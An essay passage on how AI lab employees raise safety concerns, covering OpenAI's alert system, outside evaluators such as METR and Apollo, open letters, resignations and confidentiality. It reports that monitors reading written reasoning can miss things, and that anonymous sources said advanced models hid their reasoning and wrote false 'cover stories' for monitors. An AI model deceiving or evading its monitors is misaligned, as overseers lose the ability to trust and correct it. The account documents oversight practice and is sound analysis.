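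OpenAI's monitoring system now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers could not meet. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches.

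The monitors can miss things. They rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including Anthropic's, has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing. People will sometimes notice problems the software misses, as they did in May. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. It has not said that an employee's alert will start the same 30-minute clock. That change would take very little effort, and judging by the events of May 2026, it could have brought the message board to the right people's attention about seven weeks before OpenAI began stopping the tests.

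## Going outside: evaluators, open letters, public posts and resignation

An employee whose warning gets no response inside the lab can take it to someone outside, or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman studied this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, party or government gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them stay and complain longer than they otherwise would.

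### Why easy exit can weaken criticism

A critic who could easily leave has more influence, because the company may lose her if it ignores her. She also has less to lose by speaking. In the earlier example, an employee with $5 million in shares should speak only if she values the change at more than $25 million. If a rival lab would replace $4 million of those shares, the threshold falls to $5 million.

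Critics may leave instead of speaking up. Hirschman saw this with Nigeria's railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries, while the state covered the railway's losses. A lab with plenty of money and applicants can lose its critics with almost as little pressure to improve. Suppose that 20 of its 100 safety researchers are critics, and that 30% of the critics leave each year, compared with 10% of the others. After three years, about 7 critics and 58 others remain. Without new hiring, the critics' share has fallen from 20% to 11%.

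People who leave can also put pressure on their old employer by competing with it. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. The departures may therefore have improved OpenAI's safety practices, but they also added a strong competitor to the race that many critics now blame for the danger from AI.

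Hirschman pointed out that people can't fully leave some organisations. An official who resigns over a war, for example, still lives in the country that is fighting it. Similarly, a researcher who quits a lab is still exposed to whatever its models do, so she has a reason to keep criticising it from outside.

### Evaluators whom the lab invites in

Evaluators are the outsiders closest to a lab, and can look at confidential evidence with its permission. An employee can explain a worrying test result to one of them without breaking her confidentiality agreement or having to find a journalist who understands the result. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit evaluator. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR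 doesn't accept payment from labs, though they let it use their models for free.

The terms of outside evaluations vary a great deal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with four companies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an 11-week study with much better access. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, described its own arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

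| Assessment | What the evaluators could see | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | The strongest internal models with their raw reasoning, and non-public facts about monitoring | Withdraw without the public knowing, or redact its own information, but not block publication |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
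| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Scores for unreleased models, training and staffing data, and about 15 employees, but not the unreleased models themselves | Redact non-public information, though METR could say where this mattered |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

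METR acknowledges that in the four-company pilot it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, because it depends on good relations with the companies. Any evaluator that needs companies to invite it back faces the same pressure.

### How METR contradicted an Anthropic report

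In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version. Its central estimate there was a speed-up factor just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

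METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The numerical difference between "not yet two" and "about two" is small, and METR's own estimate is uncertain. Its main finding was that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The main change in the public version was that Anthropic published a firm statement where its own staff had written a hesitant one, which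 only somebody who had read both versions could have noticed.

In May, before its November review, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. On 10 November, five days after the November review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that the review influenced the filing, but Anthropic may have reached its view before METR published it.

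Readers still have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is a more basic problem, which is that companies don't yet make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. An outside evaluator may therefore replace the company's private judgement with its own.

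Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and METR isn't independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. METR has no legal powers, unlike the supervisors inside banks to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators.

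After Gyges wrote in September, METR published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic two weeks before its shares began trading. Its publication is fairly good evidence that METR will contradict the company in public. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of power, because it can't delay a model. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, another evaluator, warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in decisions.

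OpenAI's evaluators have narrower assignments. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

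### Can staff speak freely to a reviewer?

Employees may hold back from outside reviewers for the same reasons they hold back from managers. Homewood and colleagues add some reasons specific to outside reviews. An employee may worry that talking to a reviewer breaches a confidentiality agreement. The company's lawyers may worry that a review showing the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it. When a launch raises the value of everyone's shares, colleagues may also have an unspoken understanding not to mention problems.

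Anthropic's staff spoke to METR in the weeks before the company's share offering, when such an understanding would have been most valuable. It is hard to guess the direction of any bias, though, because investors might welcome news that research had sped up, while regulators would worry about it.

Whom the evaluator interviews also matters. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew partly on interviews with key employees, who are the right people to explain a report but may not be the ones who doubt it. With only about 15 interviews, as in the 2026 study, a critical remark can be traced to a small group even if METR names no one.

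Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI could make it easier to identify employees who talk to Apollo's evaluators. The evaluators can't publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may say so and explain how the refusal limits their conclusions. The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken and rumours shouldn't be published as findings. But if an engineer told the evaluators that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, and they asked OpenAI to confirm it, her manager might guess who told them. They could protect her by first looking for the gap in the monitoring logs, if the logs are within the scope of the assessment.

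Homewood and colleagues recommend private, credibly anonymous interviews, and that management explain clearly what staff may say. A lab could go further by telling every employee in writing that speaking to an approved evaluator never breaches a confidentiality agreement, and by letting anyone request a meeting. This would be especially useful at OpenAI, because Tomek Korbak says the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

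### The 2024 Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- The company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding people's vested shares.
- It would set up an anonymous process for raising such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
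- It would support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that about half the signatories were anonymous. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, so most of the named signatories had already left. The letter disclosed no incident or test result and gave outsiders little to verify. The signatories were asking for the freedom to give such evidence later.

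OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", and that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board-level safety committee. This partly answers the second principle, but an internal hotline doesn't reach a regulator or an independent organisation. The reply did not address the fourth principle. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. The letter, the scandal over exit agreements and the complaint about OpenAI's non-disclosure terms probably all contributed, but nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

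Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly opposed the fourth principle. He agreed that the field needed some protection for whistleblowers, but argued that disclosing a lab's confidential information can be dangerous even when the person means well, and that the proposal would leave the decision to each employee's judgement. The signatories had tried to limit this by accepting that people should use an adequate internal process first. But they didn't say who decides whether that process has failed, and that would usually be the employee whose concern the company had just rejected. Achiam's argument is therefore a good one against going public straight after an internal refusal, but it is much weaker against a confidential disclosure to a regulator or evaluator, who could check the claim without making the secret public.

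### When the chief executive signs too

Two years later, insiders published a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed in public statements. In late July 2026, days after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,224 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) includes the full text and lists prominent signatories, including Amodei, Achiam, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen.

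By one count on 28 July, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, the letter's signatories made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These shares can't measure agreement with the letter, since employees who didn't sign might not have seen it or might have wanted a stronger one.

This letter is hard to call dissent. Signing it didn't require anyone to disagree with a decision by their own managers, and an Anthropic employee took little risk by signing after her chief executive had. Some may have signed because he did. The letter also described each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is much the same reason an executive would give for refusing a researcher's request for another month of testing.

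Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the danger of advanced AI, complained that the wording was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also noted that "emerging risks" could mean labs' existing problems with their models or the end of humanity, so people with very different fears could sign. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but thinks it was worth it, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories.

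Mowshowitz is probably right about the numbers, but they were useful inside the labs. An employee who had kept quiet because she thought her worry was eccentric now knew that hundreds of colleagues and the chief scientist shared some version of it. Several signatories added statements that went well beyond the letter and came closer to dissent, which was easier to do alongside so many others. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race", and his colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

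At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others signed a safety accord at the White House, pledging among other things to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Straits Times. It also covers American companies, whereas the letter's signatories had asked for an international effort. Several security incidents had made headlines between the letter and the accord, and any of them could have influenced the accord more than the letter did.

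### The September 2026 posts

In September, many lab employees began posting their fears under their own names. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote, quoting Amodei, that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Mikita Balesni of OpenAI put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10%.

Outsiders can learn from a post like Balesni's what an informed person believes, but not why. Nobody can check a figure like 10%, and the author may not be able to publish the tests it is based on. Still, if such posts together show that insiders who see the evidence every day are more worried than outsiders, that is some reason to worry, though people who already feared AI are more likely to have chosen safety jobs.

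The posts cost little to write. Three weeks after Balesni's, OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for reasons that remain in dispute.

The reaction was unusually fast. Balesni posted on 10 September, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to slow the pace of improvement and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Chan and Huamani describe the essay as a response to mounting concerns about runaway AI. Altman endorsed independent evaluators with similar access. Amodei is very unlikely to have developed the whole plan in two days, but the wider mood among staff may well have affected what he wrote and when he published it. If so, this is one of the few cases in which open criticism by employees seems to have helped influence a lab's leadership.

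### Resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning that the labs were "gaming with our lives". David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left soon afterwards and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that his former colleagues were clever and well-meaning, but that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and the stakes of its errors were growing. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with enough planning and redundancy that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, a news story reposted by LampLighter (2026), includes extracts from his article.

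Both men could make their arguments without revealing secrets. Robinson's was easier to test, because outsiders could compare the number of serious incidents at OpenAI with the number in industries that plan as he suggests. Coxon's claim about the companies' motives would be hard to prove even with full access to their email.

Testimony can go further than an essay because listeners can ask follow-up questions. Coxon later testified too. Earlier, in September 2024, William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A company can check a statement like that against its own records, and senators can demand to know what it found.

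People who resign give up unvested shares, so they are probably sincere, though they can still be wrong. They also lose their access, so every month they know less about the models that matter most. When OpenAI introduced its new safety cases and shutdown system in November, Robinson had already left and could judge them only from what the company published.

Some critics stay because they want to keep their influence. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the Johnson White House, described an "effectiveness trap" in 1968. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War kept quiet in each meeting to preserve their influence for the next, more important one. Hirschman took up Thomson's account and thought officials generally stayed too long. A safety researcher can avoid part of the trap by writing down in advance what would make her leave and showing it to a friend who will remind her.

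Few people protest publicly when they resign. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior American officials who left office between 1900 and 1970 and found that fewer than one in ten did so. British ministers protested more readily, partly because a minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament, with a salary, a platform and some prospect of returning to government, whereas an American cabinet member has no such seat. AI researchers are in a better position than the Americans because their skills are scarce. But the best-paid job for someone leaving a lab is usually at another lab, which may hesitate to hire a person who has just denounced the industry.

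### More than two dozen anonymous sources

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Researchers feared that executives would put profits before safety, and employees at more than one company thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

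These claims are far more specific than anything in the July letter, but readers can't check who made them. The sources are also few compared with the two companies' combined staff, which was about 16,000 according to the LinkedIn counts used for the letter. Twenty-five people would be less than 0.2% of that total, and some of Mills's sources worked elsewhere. The article is good evidence that some insiders hold these fears, but a weak basis for estimating how many do.

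OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. That may be a useful change, but it doesn't answer the claim that its models can't be contained during tests, which happen before release. Anthropic responded more directly. Its spokesperson objected to the suggestion that companies keep their strongest models internal, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It gave no figures, and the anonymous sources have no safe way to reply.

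In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, who have studied whistleblowing since the 1980s, offered an explanation of why some reports succeed. They count a report as effective if it helps end the wrongdoing within a reasonable time, a stricter test than getting a fair hearing. They expected a whistleblower to do better with strong evidence, personal credibility and a powerful recipient, and worse when the organisation depends heavily on the reported practice. They also expected anonymous reports to be less effective, since nobody can judge the source's credibility or ask for more evidence.

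On this account, the Axios sources chose a difficult way to press their case, because they were anonymous, couldn't publish their evidence, and objected to the development of stronger models, on which both businesses depend. An insider has a better chance when asking for something the company can grant without abandoning its plans, such as a test of whether a particular monitor misses hidden reasoning. Journalists can partly make up for anonymity and unpublished evidence by speaking to many people separately, as Mills did.

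There is also some evidence that going outside is more effective than complaining internally, but riskier for the whistleblower. Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus (1998) compared 33 American cases in which companies had wrongfully dismissed whistleblowers. Those who had gone outside tended to bring about more change and suffer more extensive retaliation. They also had better evidence, which may explain their success. The study included only people who had lost their jobs, so it left out internal complaints that managers resolved without dismissing anyone.

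### The case for confidentiality

Labs have serious reasons to restrict what insiders tell outsiders. A thief who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. Each outside reviewer is another person who could leak something, through malice or carelessness. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties had caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. To limit such risks, the evaluator METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about a model, and they discuss it under a codename.

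Some information is dangerous to publish, even as evidence of a problem. For example, an employee who publishes a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards to prove they are weak also gives that method to anyone who wants to misuse the model. She would do better to show it to the lab, an evaluator and perhaps a government institute, and tell the public only that the safeguards failed.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment, saying that the removed information could accelerate other developers. An insider who wants AI development to slow down should take this argument seriously, because a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help its competitors do the same. Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that the details were also commercially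 sensitive. Because the public's interest and the company's coincide here, outsiders can't tell which one motivated a particular redaction. A second evaluator with no stake in the first report could read the redacted passages and check whether each one needed to be hidden.

The labs also need colleagues to trust one another. Achiam warned in 2024 that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected those staff to denounce a launch later. Insiders are valuable because they hear about problems early, and being excluded from these meetings would make that harder. But colleagues can also lose trust when a company labels anything embarrassing "confidential".

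These reasons support secrecy about methods, designs and unfixed weaknesses, but they give much less support to hiding a conclusion. If Anthropic had said publicly in August that it might already have doubled its pace, competitors would have learned almost nothing, and the public would have learned of the company's uncertainty three months before METR disclosed it.
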